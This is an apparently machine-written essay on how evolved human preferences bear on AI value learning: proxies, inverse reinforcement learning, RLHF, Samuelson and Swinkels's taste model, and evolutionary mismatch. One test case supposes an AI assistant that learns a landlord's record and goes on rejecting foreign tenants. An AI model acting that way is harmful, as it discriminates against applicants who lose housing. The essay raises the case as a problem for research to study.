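# Evolved Human Preferences and What Value Learning Should Recover

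## Evolved preferences and the four things an AI could be taught to serve

The usual explanation for why people like sweet food is evolutionary. Sugar supplies energy, and for most of human history it came from fruit and honey, which were not always available. Ancestors who liked the taste ate more of these foods when they found them, and so were more likely to survive and have children. Shops now sell sugar cheaply at all hours, but people's taste for it has not changed, and many eat more sweet food than they themselves think wise.

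The sweet tooth complicates value learning, the family of methods by which an AI system infers what it should aim at from people's choices, ratings or words. Suppose an AI assistant orders groceries for a man who has bought biscuits every week for a year but has told the assistant that he wants to eat less sugar. The assistant could go by what he buys or by what he has said. It could instead aim for the nourishment that a liking for sweetness once secured, for what he would want if he thought the matter through, or for his health, regardless of what he wants. A *target* is what a value learner has to recover and serve, and these are all different targets.

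Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, divide AI value alignment into a technical problem (how to make a system act on given values) and a normative one (which values those should be). They note that the normative problem has had much less attention. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that designers of value learners have no satisfactory definition of human values to work from, and that the standard concept of preference does not supply one. Evolution bears on the normative problem because many other wants may, like the sweet tooth, have arisen under conditions that have since changed.

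### Terms from biology

*Fitness* is an organism's expected success in passing on its genes, including the copies carried by its relatives. An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Psychology* distinguishes adaptations from adaptive traits, which raise fitness now. A trait can be either without the other. For example, looking both ways before crossing a road is adaptive because it keeps people alive, but it isn't an adaptation to traffic, since our Stone Age ancestors had no cars.

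The *selected function* of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Eating sweet things supplies calories and also rots teeth, but the liking for sweetness spread because of the calories. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, write the liking as an if–then rule: if there is sweet-tasting food, eat it immediately. Sweetness stands in for calories in this rule, which makes it a *proxy*, something that one pursues or measures in place of another thing with which it was correlated. According to *The Human Sweet Tooth*, sweetness is a sign of safety as well as of energy, since sweet things are rarely poisonous. Antifreeze is an exception. It is sweet, and it kills dogs that drink it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, treats tastes in general as proxies for natural selection itself. An animal that spits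 out a bitter berry rejects the poison before it can be killed by it. People also build proxies on purpose, as when a school judges its teaching by exam scores.

*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines *evolutionary mismatch* as a change of environment that stops a trait from producing its selected function, or impairs it. The change need not be harmful. Mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats, and where there are no cats, those mechanisms accomplish nothing but the mice are better off. Whether something counts as mismatch also depends on how one describes the function. Diet cola is an easy case because it has the sweetness without the calories. Chocolate has plenty of calories, so it counts only if the function was something wider, such as keeping the eater healthy enough to raise children.

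Scholars disagree about how many human wants are adaptations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Psychology* reports a broad consensus among philosophers of biology that evolutionary psychology, the research programme behind many explanations of wants as adaptations, is deeply flawed, though not all of them deny that evolution is relevant to the mind.

The phrase "adaptive preferences" can also mislead, because in philosophy it refers to wants that people have altered to fit what the world offers them, not to evolved adaptations. *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (Schulz, 2014) gives the example of someone who would like a new car and can either spend savings on one or come to prefer the old car and the savings. Philosophers such as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry about graver cases, in which women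 under oppression come to prefer a life with few political and social freedoms. Such a preference forms within one lifetime, under poor options, whereas a sweet tooth is inherited from ancestors and appears in rich and poor alike. Both raise doubts about taking a want at face value, but for different reasons.

### The cause of a want and its content

The evolutionary explanation for why a want exists is separate from what the person wants. Biologists explain parents' love for their children by the genes they share, since genes that inclined parents to look after their young left more copies of themselves. But parents love the child, not the genes, and a couple who dote on their adopted baby aren't mistaken about whose genes she carries.

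Pinker, in *Against Nature*, traces much of the confusion about evolved preferences to the metaphor of the selfish gene. He argues that genes have goals only metaphorically, while people have real goals, which concern health, lovers, children and friends. He warns against mistaking the genes' "goals" for people's deepest hidden motives. The technical vocabulary adds to the confusion. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, remarks that by biologists' definition, a loving mother who sacrifices herself for her children is acting selfishly.

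Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* further separates a preference's cause, consequence and meaning. Taste buds that favor sugar exist because a long line of ancestors liked sugar, ate and reproduced. Today they may lead to overeating and worse health. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, leaves the meaning of eating chocolate to the eater's own moral philosophy. He thinks chocolate tastes good, wishes it were less harmful, and would accept a redesign of either the chocolate or his biochemistry. A value learner could not infer these views from even a complete ancestral history of his taste buds.

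### How a machine gets a goal from behaviour

A planner starts with a reward, a number attached to each outcome, and works out which actions will get the most of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. Since nobody chooses perfectly, it also needs a model of error. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*), in which the probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)). Here U(c) is the choice's expected utility, roughly how much reward it brings on average, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option.

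Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit eight times in ten. The odds are 4 to 1, and exp(1.4) is about 4, so with β set at 1 the learner infers that cake is worth about 1.4 units more to this person than fruit. If it then plans on the person's behalf, it will plan for cake. The model allows only for random errors, so the learner counts a steady pull toward sugar as reward.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, uses people's judgments of a machine's output. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, call it the dominant technical approach to aligning AI with human values. It usually starts with a language model that has already learned to predict words from a vast body of text. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a human evaluator picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score each answer. *Efficient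 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2. It is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 1.4 means that the evaluator picks the higher-scoring answer about eight times in ten. This is the same calculation as in the cake example, with two options and β set to 1.

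In the last stage, the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If evaluators tend to prefer an answer that recommends a second slice to one that recommends an apple, the finished model will tend to recommend the slice. The reward model is a proxy, in the sense above, for the evaluators, and their choices are a proxy for whatever the developers hoped to capture.

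According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), much of the AI safety literature treats preferences as a target to infer from behaviour or feedback and then optimize. The same data can instead be used as evidence about something else, as a doctor uses what patients ask for.

### Four candidate targets

An *expressed preference* is what a person wants as shown by their choices, ratings or statements. A system with this target takes those preferences as they stand when it ranks outcomes, regardless of where they came from. Purchases and statements can disagree, as they did for the man with the biscuits, so a designer who chooses this target still has to decide which expressions count for more.

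A system could instead aim at *selected functions*, the effects that led selection to favour people's wants. It would treat the man's liking for biscuits as a mechanism for getting nourishment, and try to keep him nourished. Its designers would have to decide how far along the causal chain to go, since calories mattered to selection only because they helped people survive, and survival only because it helped them leave descendants. In *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, Dearnaley makes the related proposal that evolutionary psychology should supply the definition of "human values" that value learners lack, and a "theory of errors" about when people might be wrong in what they value, for example in circumstances far from those in which their intuitions evolved.

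*Reflective preferences* are what a person would want after specified improvements in information, reasoning or imagination. The set of improvements is called the *idealization*, and different idealizations may give different answers. For example, full knowledge of what sugar does to the body might make someone want to give up biscuits, but vividly imagining a year without them might make the same person want to keep eating them. The best-known proposal of this type, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, idealizes humanity as a whole.

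The remaining candidate is something other than preferences, such as welfare or a set of shared norms. Welfare means how well a person's life goes for them, whether or not they want what makes it go well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards negotiate them. Kazeev and Phan propose competence as the objective, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The man's wants can still count under any of these schemes, but only as much as welfare or the norms require.

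Dale and Saad divide the possible targets differently. They group actual and idealized preferences together as "psychological" targets. They add procedural targets, such as the result of a referendum, and normative targets, which a designer may specify directly (benefiting all sentient beings, for example) or indirectly (whatever the true moral theory endorses). Selected functions don't fit easily into any of these categories, because they are facts about ancestry. Dale and Saad also suggest that the correct target may depend on the system. It may be fine for a personal assistant to follow its user's preferences if it can't significantly affect anyone else, but they think a system that could shape the whole future of humanity should not follow one person's whims.

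### Three test cases

The four targets differ most clearly over particular wants, three of which make useful tests. One is the sweet tooth, which people often regret. It mostly harms the person who has it, and that person often also wants to be healthy or thin, which conflicts with it.

Love of one's children has as plain an evolutionary explanation as any human want, and people usually endorse this love. Few parents who learned the explanation would wish to love their children less. But acting on that love can disadvantage other people. A parent who asks an AI system to help get a daughter into a good school is asking it to help her compete against other people's children.

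Suspicion of outsiders is the hard case. Yong and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that it evolved as a defence against disease, because outsiders were more likely to carry pathogens that locals had no resistance to, and locals who kept their distance may have fared better. Some people find this suspicion in themselves and disown it as prejudice, while others defend it as prudence or loyalty and might go on defending it after long thought. It also mostly harms people other than those who feel it. For example, a landlord who has turned away foreign applicants for years might ask an AI assistant to draw up his shortlists. An assistant that learned only from his record would reject them too, since it would have learned nothing about what the applicants want.

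## Why natural selection makes animals want food and sex rather than offspring

Natural selection favours traits for their effect on fitness, yet it produced animals that want food and sex for their own sake. An animal that wanted only descendants might seem better designed, since it would eat because it knew that starving animals don't breed, and would lose interest in sugar as soon as sugar began to shorten its life. People don't behave this way. They use contraception, and Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* that birth rates fell when incomes rose in modern times. A small group of economists has tried to explain why selection gave animals these wants, and most of their explanations depend on what an animal can and can't know.

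### What one lifetime is too short to teach

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that an animal would never have enough data to work out what to eat by counting its offspring. It has only a few young in its life, so luck would hide the difference between one diet and another. An inherited liking for food avoids this problem because it reflects what happened to a very large number of ancestors. Robson compares the liking to the points that a chess program gives for each piece left on the board. The program can't search to the end of the game, so it relies on scores that were associated with winning in many complete games.

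Rayo and Robson distinguish between inherited and local information. Food has always helped animals survive, so selection has had time to build in a liking for it, but only the individual can see where the food is today. In their model, an animal with the right inherited likings and its own local information makes the best choice that the two together allow.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue in *Information, evolution and utility* that mutation can adjust a taste far more easily than it can produce inborn knowledge of why the taste is useful. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, and have more young as a result, the liking spreads without any of them knowing about vitamin A. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those affect births would need a far longer run of lucky mutations. They remark that a description of basic grammar fits into a couple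 of dozen pages, while a summary of what we know about nutrition would fill thousands. Selection also could not have spread a wish for genetic fitness itself, because it can spread only variants that already exist, and no ancestor had the concept of fitness needed to form a heritable wish for it.

### A taste as a correction for error

Samuelson and Swinkels model this with an agent that meets one opportunity, such as a chance to eat, and can accept or reject it. Success means living long enough to reproduce. Accepting leads to success with probability p and rejecting with probability q, so the true advantage of accepting is Δ = p − q. The agent sees only a noisy signal of each probability. It uses the same rule to turn each signal into an estimate, then subtracts its estimate of q from its estimate of p to get δ, its guess at Δ. The single rule represents the limits of inborn knowledge.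 The agent can't know that its signals about one danger are more reliable than its signals about another.

The agent gets a utility of 1 from success, 0 from failure, and y, its taste for accepting, from the act itself, whatever follows. It accepts when y + δ > 0, where δ is how much it thinks accepting will change its chance of success. An agent with y = 0 eats only when it thinks eating will help it survive, but an agent with y = 0.2 also eats when it thinks eating will lower its chance of survival by less than 0.2.

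To find the y that brings the most successes, imagine making the taste very slightly stronger. An agent whose guess is well above −y was going to accept anyway, and one whose guess is well below −y still rejects. The only decisions that change are those where δ is almost exactly −y, and in those cases the agent now accepts. Whether this helps depends on the average true advantage in just those cases, which is E(Δ | δ = −y), the expected value of Δ given that the agent's guess is −y. If it is positive, a stronger taste brings more successes, and if it is negative, a weaker one does. The best taste is therefore the one at which

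E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0.

(This assumes that the average true advantage never falls as the guess rises.) Having no taste is therefore best only if E(Δ | δ = 0) = 0, meaning that options the agent judges equally good are equally good on average.

The condition is easiest to use when the true advantage rises linearly with the guess, so that E(Δ | δ = t) = a + bt, with a and b positive. Setting t = −y gives a − by = 0, so y = a/b. For example, if a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the best taste is 0.2. If the agent's guesses average 0.6, the true advantage averages 0.4, so the agent overrates eating on average, but the best taste still pushes it to eat more. Overrating does no harm when the guess is high, because eating is right in those cases anyway. The harmful mistakes occur when the guess is slightly below zero. At a guess of −0.1, an agent without the taste refuses to eat, although eating would raise its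 chances by 0.05 on average.

The strength of a want is thus a poor guide to the worth of the thing wanted, even if worth means only fitness. It reflects the agent's error at the point of indifference. Worth has some influence, since a very valuable act tends to have a large a, but an agent that understood an act's value perfectly would need no taste for it. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of courtship, which needs no appeal of its own if people like sex and know what leads to it. At the other extreme, when the agent's information is nearly worthless, b is close to zero and the taste becomes overwhelming. Nobody can go for long without blinking, and people who swallow water the wrong way can hardly help coughing, even at a dinner party. These urges are so strong because people very rarely have good reason to think that holding back would be wise.

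The same reasoning applies to fears. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp whose snakes kill one visitor in a thousand while the rest notice nothing, and a mushroom that kills two in a thousand people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but someone who wrongly thinks it is safe will probably get sick, survive and learn to avoid it. Someone who makes the same mistake about the swamp will keep crossing it until a snake bites. Selection should therefore produce a stronger fear of snakes, one that persists even when people are told that a particular snake is harmless.

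### What the taste does when the odds change

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the chance of success from accepting, p, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The chance of success from rejecting, q, is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1 that carries no information. When the agent sees no difference between the options, p averages 1/2, so accepting is better by 1/6 on average. More generally, E(Δ | δ = t) = 1/6 + t/2, so the best taste is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

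Samuelson and Swinkels do not consider what this taste does in a different world, but it is easy to work out from their model. Suppose q rises from 1/3 to 0.8 with everything else unchanged, as if full granaries had made it much safer to skip a meal. The linear formula becomes −0.3 + t/2, so the best taste is now −0.6, a distaste. The success rates in the table are calculated from the paper's assumptions but do not appear in the paper. Given p, the agent accepts with probability p + y (or 0 if that sum is negative and 1 if it exceeds 1), and its overall chance of success is q plus the average of (p − q) times the probability of accepting.

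| Taste | Success when q = 1/3 | Success when q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1/3, best in the old world | 0.525 | 0.628 |
| y = 0, no taste | 0.500 | 0.733 |
| y = −0.6, best in the new world | 0.376 | 0.805 |
| An agent that knows q | 0.556 | 0.820 |

In the old world the taste raised success by only about 0.025, which was enough for selection to favour it. In the new world it lowers success by 0.105, about four times as much. The agent with the inherited taste still accepts 78% of its opportunities, whereas an agent with the best taste would accept 8%. A smaller change would also do damage, because the taste becomes worse than having none once q passes about 0.42.

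The agent still has a higher success rate than its ancestors, 0.628 against 0.525, because the new world is much safer. A mismatched taste can therefore be harmful even in a population that is healthier than its ancestors were. The example shows how a taste that once helped a little can come to harm a lot. An agent that could learn about q, as people can by reading about diet, would suffer less. The sizes of these effects depend on the numbers chosen, so they are not estimates of how much sugar harms people.

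### Why a steak in sight is harder to refuse

Samuelson and Swinkels built the model to explain what economists call choice-set dependence, which means that how much people want one thing can depend on what else is in front of them. Someone who is happy with a salad finds it less appealing when a steak starts grilling nearby.

Suppose a hunter must sometimes decide whether to go on a hunt that would end in a steak, and sometimes whether to eat a steak he already has. He can judge fairly well whether a hunt is too dangerous, because he can observe how the movements of game change. He is worse at judging whether he can safely skip a meal, because famine can follow many good years. His errors differ between the two decisions, so a single y will not correct both.

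A second feeling solves the problem. Let y be the utility of eating steak, and z the utility of leaving uneaten a steak that he can see and smell. When he decides whether to hunt, the pull toward steak is y. At the table it is y − z, because eating gives him pleasure and also spares him the discomfort of refusing. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's numerical examples, the best pull is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 at the table, so y = 1/8 and z = −1/4. Eating the steak is mildly pleasant, and looking at it without eating is twice as unpleasant as eating it is pleasant.

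Many people will recognise this from putting the cashews away before dinner. They like it best when no cashews are in sight, next best when they are eating them, and least when they are looking at them and holding back. Someone like this may avoid a steakhouse even when certain they would order the salad. An AI that saw only what such people ate in steakhouses would infer different preferences than one that saw which restaurants they avoided.

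In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent with this sort of inner conflict does better than one without it, even in the environment where it evolved. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore reject the idea that modern life explains the conflict. People's struggles with their appetites are not, on their own, evidence of evolutionary mismatch.

They also draw practical advice from the model. A strong urge is evidence that an act usually served our ancestors well, or that people's own information about it was usually poor. A pregnant woman should give some weight to her cravings, and unease about a business deal is probably worth heeding. The urge to put on twenty pounds before winter deserves less weight, because starvation is now less likely. Sometimes we also understand what an urge is for but don't share that aim, so the fact that sex is fun doesn't prove that it is good for us.

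### Why rewarding play can beat rewarding food

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model each agent makes one decision and dies. Real animals learn, and one might expect learning to remove the need for so many separate wants. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated animals that learn by trial and error from a reward signal. They separated the reward, which the animal receives from moment to moment, from fitness, which is a score for its whole life. An *optimal reward function* is then the one that produces the fittest lives:

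r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)].

Here h is the animal's life in a randomly drawn environment as it learns from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E averages over environments and luck. A reward for fitness itself is one of the candidates.

In their first experiment, the animal lived on a 6 × 6 grid with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it in the step right after opening the box. Each meal added one point of fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which differed in the value they gave to each combination of hunger and open, half-open or closed boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the animal's life and held food for the next 10,000.

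The best reward function in that version gave a high reward for eating, as expected. It also made opening a box less unpleasant than other moments of hunger. An animal with this reward function played with the empty boxes during the first half of its life, so it already knew where they were and how to reach them when the food arrived. It then ran back and forth between them and ate from both. An animal with the best reward function that rewarded only eating tended to stay by one box, waiting for it to close so that it could open it again. Some reward functions encouraged too much play, and animals with them kept both boxes open even longer but didn't stop to eat.

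The second experiment had a larger effect. A worm lay hidden at the end of one of three corridors, and whenever the animal ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The animal could see the worm only when standing on it, and it learned to expect food where it had found food before. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and averaged about one worm in 10,000 steps. An animal that moved at random averaged 60. With the best reward, the animal ate 409. That reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to doing things the animal had not done recently as to eating.

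The best reward function beat the reward for fitness alone, which is unsurprising because a search that includes the plain fitness reward can't do worse than it. The size of the gap and the rewards that produced it are more informative. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to the animals' limitations. A reward for eating would have been enough if the animals in the first experiment had lived long enough in an unchanging world, with a learning method sure to find the best behaviour eventually. This result agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels that wants for things other than fitness make up for what the animal can't work out, and it extends the idea from tastes to curiosity and play.

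### Choosing, enjoying and wanting

So far, a want has been a single quantity that both drives choice and measures satisfaction. But the value that guides a choice, called *decision utility*, can differ from the satisfaction that follows, called *experienced utility*. The psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that people expect to be happier in California, largely because of the weather, but that people who live there are no happier than anyone else. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, ask why selection would produce people who make this mistake.

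Their explanation starts from two limits on the brain. Pleasure has a minimum and a maximum strength, and people can't reliably tell apart two options that feel almost equally good. Robson had earlier compared this to reading a voltmeter. If the range is too wide, the needle hardly moves, and if it is too narrow, the needle jumps to the end. People can best tell options apart when the range of their feelings matches the options at hand, so the range should shift when circumstances change. Robson cites supporting recordings from monkeys, in which certain neurons responded strongly to a middling reward when the alternative was worse and weakly when the alternative was better.

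Suppose someone moves house and their range of feelings shifts to suit the new life. In one case that Robson and Samuelson work out, expected satisfaction after the first choice is 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the choice was. A person who foresaw this would have no reason to choose well. In the model, selection therefore favours people who don't foresee it and who overestimate how much a choice will change how they feel.

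A version of another of their examples shows how foresight would reduce fitness. An investment of size x, between 0 and 1, reduces fitness by x² at once and by x² again later, and eventually adds 2x. Total fitness is 2x − 2x², which is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.5. People without foresight choose this amount, but people who know that their feelings will adjust to the early loss ignore it, invest everything and end up with a total fitness of zero.

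Some psychologists conclude from such findings that people should choose by predicting their future satisfaction. In this model, choosing this way could only lower fitness. Robson and Samuelson add that conscious beings have no duty to maximise fitness, but they see little reason to treat experienced utility as the true standard instead. If they are right, an AI that learns from people's choices and one that learns from their satisfaction ratings could reach different conclusions about the same person, even if that person's judgment is sound.

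The neuroscientist Kent Berridge draws a different distinction, between two processes that can operate at the same time. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, and it depends heavily on the brain chemical dopamine. "Liking" is the pleasure of the reward. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine will starve beside food unless someone feeds them, yet they still lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues. In addiction, wanting can grow while liking does not. Unlike Robson and Samuelson's gap, which opens because feelings adjust after a choice, Berridge's gap between wanting and liking can exist before any choice, so someone may reach for another biscuit without expecting to enjoy it much.

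### Genes, learning and culture

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky applies the proxy story to nearly everything people care about. Selection favored fitness alone, but it left people with what he calls a thousand shards of desire, including desires for sugar, sex, status, music, novelty and the love of learning. He attributes this mainly to history, since learning from rewards evolved long before reasoning, and reasoning was then used to pursue the rewards already in place. He thinks a human engineer would have scrapped the old rewards and built a creature that reasoned directly about fitness. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent with poor information does better with tastes than without them, which suggests that the engineer would also have needed to give the creature a great deal of knowledge.

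Quintin Pope and Alex Turner also use the word "shards", but for something that people learn. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates their theory with friendship. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to visit the friend. After many such moments, the person has a lasting disposition to seek out friends, which becomes active in the right situations. *Shard Theory*, an essay on whether the theory is true of humans, gives their example of a baby who likes juice and comes to value each step that leads to the juice pouch. In Pope and Turner's theory, genes supply crude reward circuits, and experience builds the values. One argument for this view is that genes can specify a response to sweetness, but it isn't obvious how they could specify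 a response to ideas that a brain forms only later, such as justice or a particular friend.

Some evidence suggests that the inherited part is richer than this. Singh and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats chose to explore instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The animals' interest didn't fade once exploring stopped bringing food, though it should have if they had merely learned that exploring leads to food. Babies explore too soon after birth to have learned it that way. Exploring therefore seems to be rewarding in itself. Twin studies also show that genes account for part of the variation among people in many psychological traits, but this is weaker evidence because genes could produce such differences by changing how people learn.

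The two views can be reconciled. The animals in the boxes experiment inherited a reward for opening boxes, because boxes mattered in every environment, but had to learn where the boxes were, because that varied. Similarly, people would inherit the pleasure they take in a friend's smile but develop an attachment to a particular friend through learning. Pope and Turner are surely right that the particular things people value come mostly from experience, but this learning had to start from inherited rewards, and the proxy story is about those rewards.

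Culture is harder to fit into this explanation. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) summarises research on how people acquire norms and dispositions by watching others and by being praised or punished. It cites a description of cultural evolution as Lamarckian, meaning that people pass on what they acquire during their lives. A want can spread this way without helping anyone's genes. If admired people have small families and others copy them, the wish for a small family will spread even though those who hold it leave fewer descendants. Culture can also reverse an inherited reaction. Millions of people love chilli, for example, even though it burns the mouth by setting off pain receptors.

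Some evolved patterns of choice may not reflect a want for anything in particular. Brennan and colleagues describe a population in which one action produces offspring in 80% of generations, a second action does so in the other 20%, and anyone who picks the wrong action leaves none. An individual does best by always choosing the first action. But a lineage whose members all did so would die out the first time the second action was the right one. The lineage that grows fastest chooses the first action 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so its members succeed only 68% of the time. An observer who assumed that each member was pursuing its own success would interpret choices of the second action as errors.

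The proxy explanation works best for wants that appear early in life and in nearly every society, and that respond to a cue whose importance people could not have discovered for themselves. The taste for sweetness, the desire for warmth, sexual attraction, the aversion to pain and the fear of snakes all fit this description, and curiosity fits it fairly well. The explanation accounts for little of why someone wants to be a dentist, keep the Sabbath or see a particular football team win. It also doesn't apply directly to money, which Rayo and Robson class as something people want as a means to other things.

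Of the three test cases, only the sweet tooth fits the evolutionary account almost completely. Parents probably inherit the tendency to love a child, but they learn from those around them that a loving parent should want a good school. Suspicion of outsiders is the most mixed case. Even if people inherit a wariness of strangers, no gene specifies which groups a landlord will regard as foreign, and he may have learned from his neighbours to believe that those groups make bad tenants.

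## What research on evolutionary mismatch shows about human preferences

Biologists and psychologists disagree about what counts as an evolutionary mismatch. Cofnas considers only whether a trait still performs the function it was selected for, so the results of a mismatch can be good or bad. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines a mismatch as a bad consequence that follows when a trait that evolved in one environment has to operate in another.

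### Losing a function and losing welfare

The two definitions overlap, but each covers cases that the other leaves out. Lloyd and colleagues would not count Cofnas's example of mice in a place without cats as a mismatch, because the mice are better off. Many birds on remote islands have no fear of mammals, which becomes deadly when mammalian predators arrive. Their fearlessness may once have been useful, since it left them free to do other things, or it may have built up through mutations that selection never removed. Lloyd and colleagues call it a mismatch either way, but Cofnas's definition leaves out fearlessness that built up by chance, because it never had a function to lose.

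*Evolutionary mismatch* (Manus, 2018) gives another definition, in which mismatch occurs when selection no longer favours gene variants that used to be adaptive. This definition is about selection and does not cover how well people's lives are going.

The choice of definition matters because a trait can stop serving its evolved function without reducing anyone's welfare. Contraception stops sexual desire from leading to births, which is a clear mismatch under Cofnas's definition. Lloyd and colleagues say that harm usually means lower fitness but can also mean lower welfare. Contraceptives lower the fitness of a couple who want no more children, but let them live the life they want. An AI that treated mismatched preferences as mistaken would conclude that something had gone wrong with the couple's desire for each other.

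People can even be better off when an evolved trait does not perform its function. Cofnas mentions the hypothesis that depression evolved to make people withdraw from hopeless goals. If that is right, a world that never triggered depression would be better, even though depression would not serve its function there. A trait can also work as it did for our ancestors and still make people miserable. Yong and colleagues point out that anxiety under threat and pain after a loss may be normal functioning, and they warn against calling every kind of strain a mismatch.

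Neither definition covers harm to other people well, because Lloyd and colleagues are concerned with the fitness or well-being of the organism that has the trait. If suspicion of outsiders is a defence against disease, Yong and colleagues would expect many false alarms, because missing a real infection does more harm than shunning a healthy person. The same defence can react even to obesity or old age as if they were signs of illness. In a modern city, where people meet strangers all day at little risk, the suspicion may have lost most of its protective value. But the landlord may lose very little through his suspicion, while the applicants he rejects lose a home. That harm to them is the worst thing about his preference, and it is a separate problem from mismatch.

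### Where the process breaks down

Cofnas sorts mismatches by where the link between a trait and its function fails. Sometimes the trait doesn't develop properly, as when children with a genetic susceptibility become short-sighted because they learn to read early. Sometimes it develops but has no effect. White peppered moths, for example, lost their camouflage when factory smoke killed the lichen on English trees. An animal may also misread its surroundings, as a jackdaw reared by a human does when it grows up to court humans. Or the animal may respond in a way that no longer has the result it used to. Cats that live in flats stalk shadows and pounce on balls of string, but they get their food from a dish.

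People don't detect shared genes directly, so sexual aversion between siblings seems to rely on cues such as having lived together as children. These cues can misidentify relatives. Siblings who grew up apart often feel strongly attracted to each other when they meet as adults, and knowing that they are related does little, on its own, to prevent this. The same people are usually averse to sex with the adoptive family they grew up with, even when they know they aren't genetically related.

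Cats also show that an animal can want to perform each step of hunting separately from wanting the food. Cofnas describes a cat shut in a room where someone releases one mouse after another. At first the cat stalks, pounces, kills and eats. After several mice it kills without eating, then catches mice and lets them go, and finally only stalks. In the wild most hunts fail, so a cat needs a larger appetite for stalking than for eating. A system that served only the function hunting evolved for, which is getting food, would keep the cat well fed but give it nothing to stalk.

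### Beer bottles and solar panels

The clearest evidence of mismatch comes from animals, because researchers can alter a single cue and observe the response. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen described how animals can respond more strongly to an exaggerated cue than to the real thing. An oystercatcher will ignore its own egg and try to sit on a giant model. Biologists call such objects *supernormal stimuli*, and people sometimes make them by accident. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, which Yong and colleagues say exaggerate the colour, gloss, texture and size of a female. New surroundings can also weaken a cue. Frogs in city wetlands hear thinner choruses than frogs at natural ponds, and this interferes with their breeding.

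Biologists call it an *evolutionary trap* when a cue that used to be reliable leads animals into bad choices. Lloyd and colleagues give the well-documented example of insects that lay their eggs in water and find it by looking for polarized light, which vibrates mostly in one direction, as light does after reflecting off a pond. Gábor Horváth and colleagues measured the light from solar panels and offered several species a choice of surfaces. The panels polarized light more strongly than water did, and the insects preferred them and laid their eggs there, which left them with no offspring. When the researchers added white borders, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive, though the insects' preference for polarized light had not changed.

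This case meets nearly all of Lloyd and colleagues' requirements for a mismatch claim. They say researchers should identify the population and the trait, give evidence that the trait is heritable, show what it did in the old environment and what harm it does in the new one, and find the mechanism linking the trait to the harm. Ponds still exist, so researchers can study the insects' ancestral environment rather than guess at it. The human evidence is seldom so complete. As Lloyd and colleagues note, researchers can't produce a person who dislikes sugar and fat and see how that person would have fared.

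Cofnas suggests that the suburban lawn is a supernormal stimulus for people, because it is greener and more even than any grassland our ancestors knew. He cites a study in which children who had never been to a tropical savannah chose it from photographs of several landscapes as the best place to live or visit. This is some evidence for an inherited taste, although adults come to like familiar landscapes about as much. The study did not test the further guess that lawns appeal to people because they exaggerate a savannah.

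### What people eat when they can eat as much as they like

Researchers have tested the human desire for food more directly than any other. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (2019), Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues had 20 adults live in a hospital research ward for four weeks. The volunteers spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, made mostly from cheap industrial ingredients and additives, and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. The meals offered on both diets were matched for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much or as little as they wanted. On average, they ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet.

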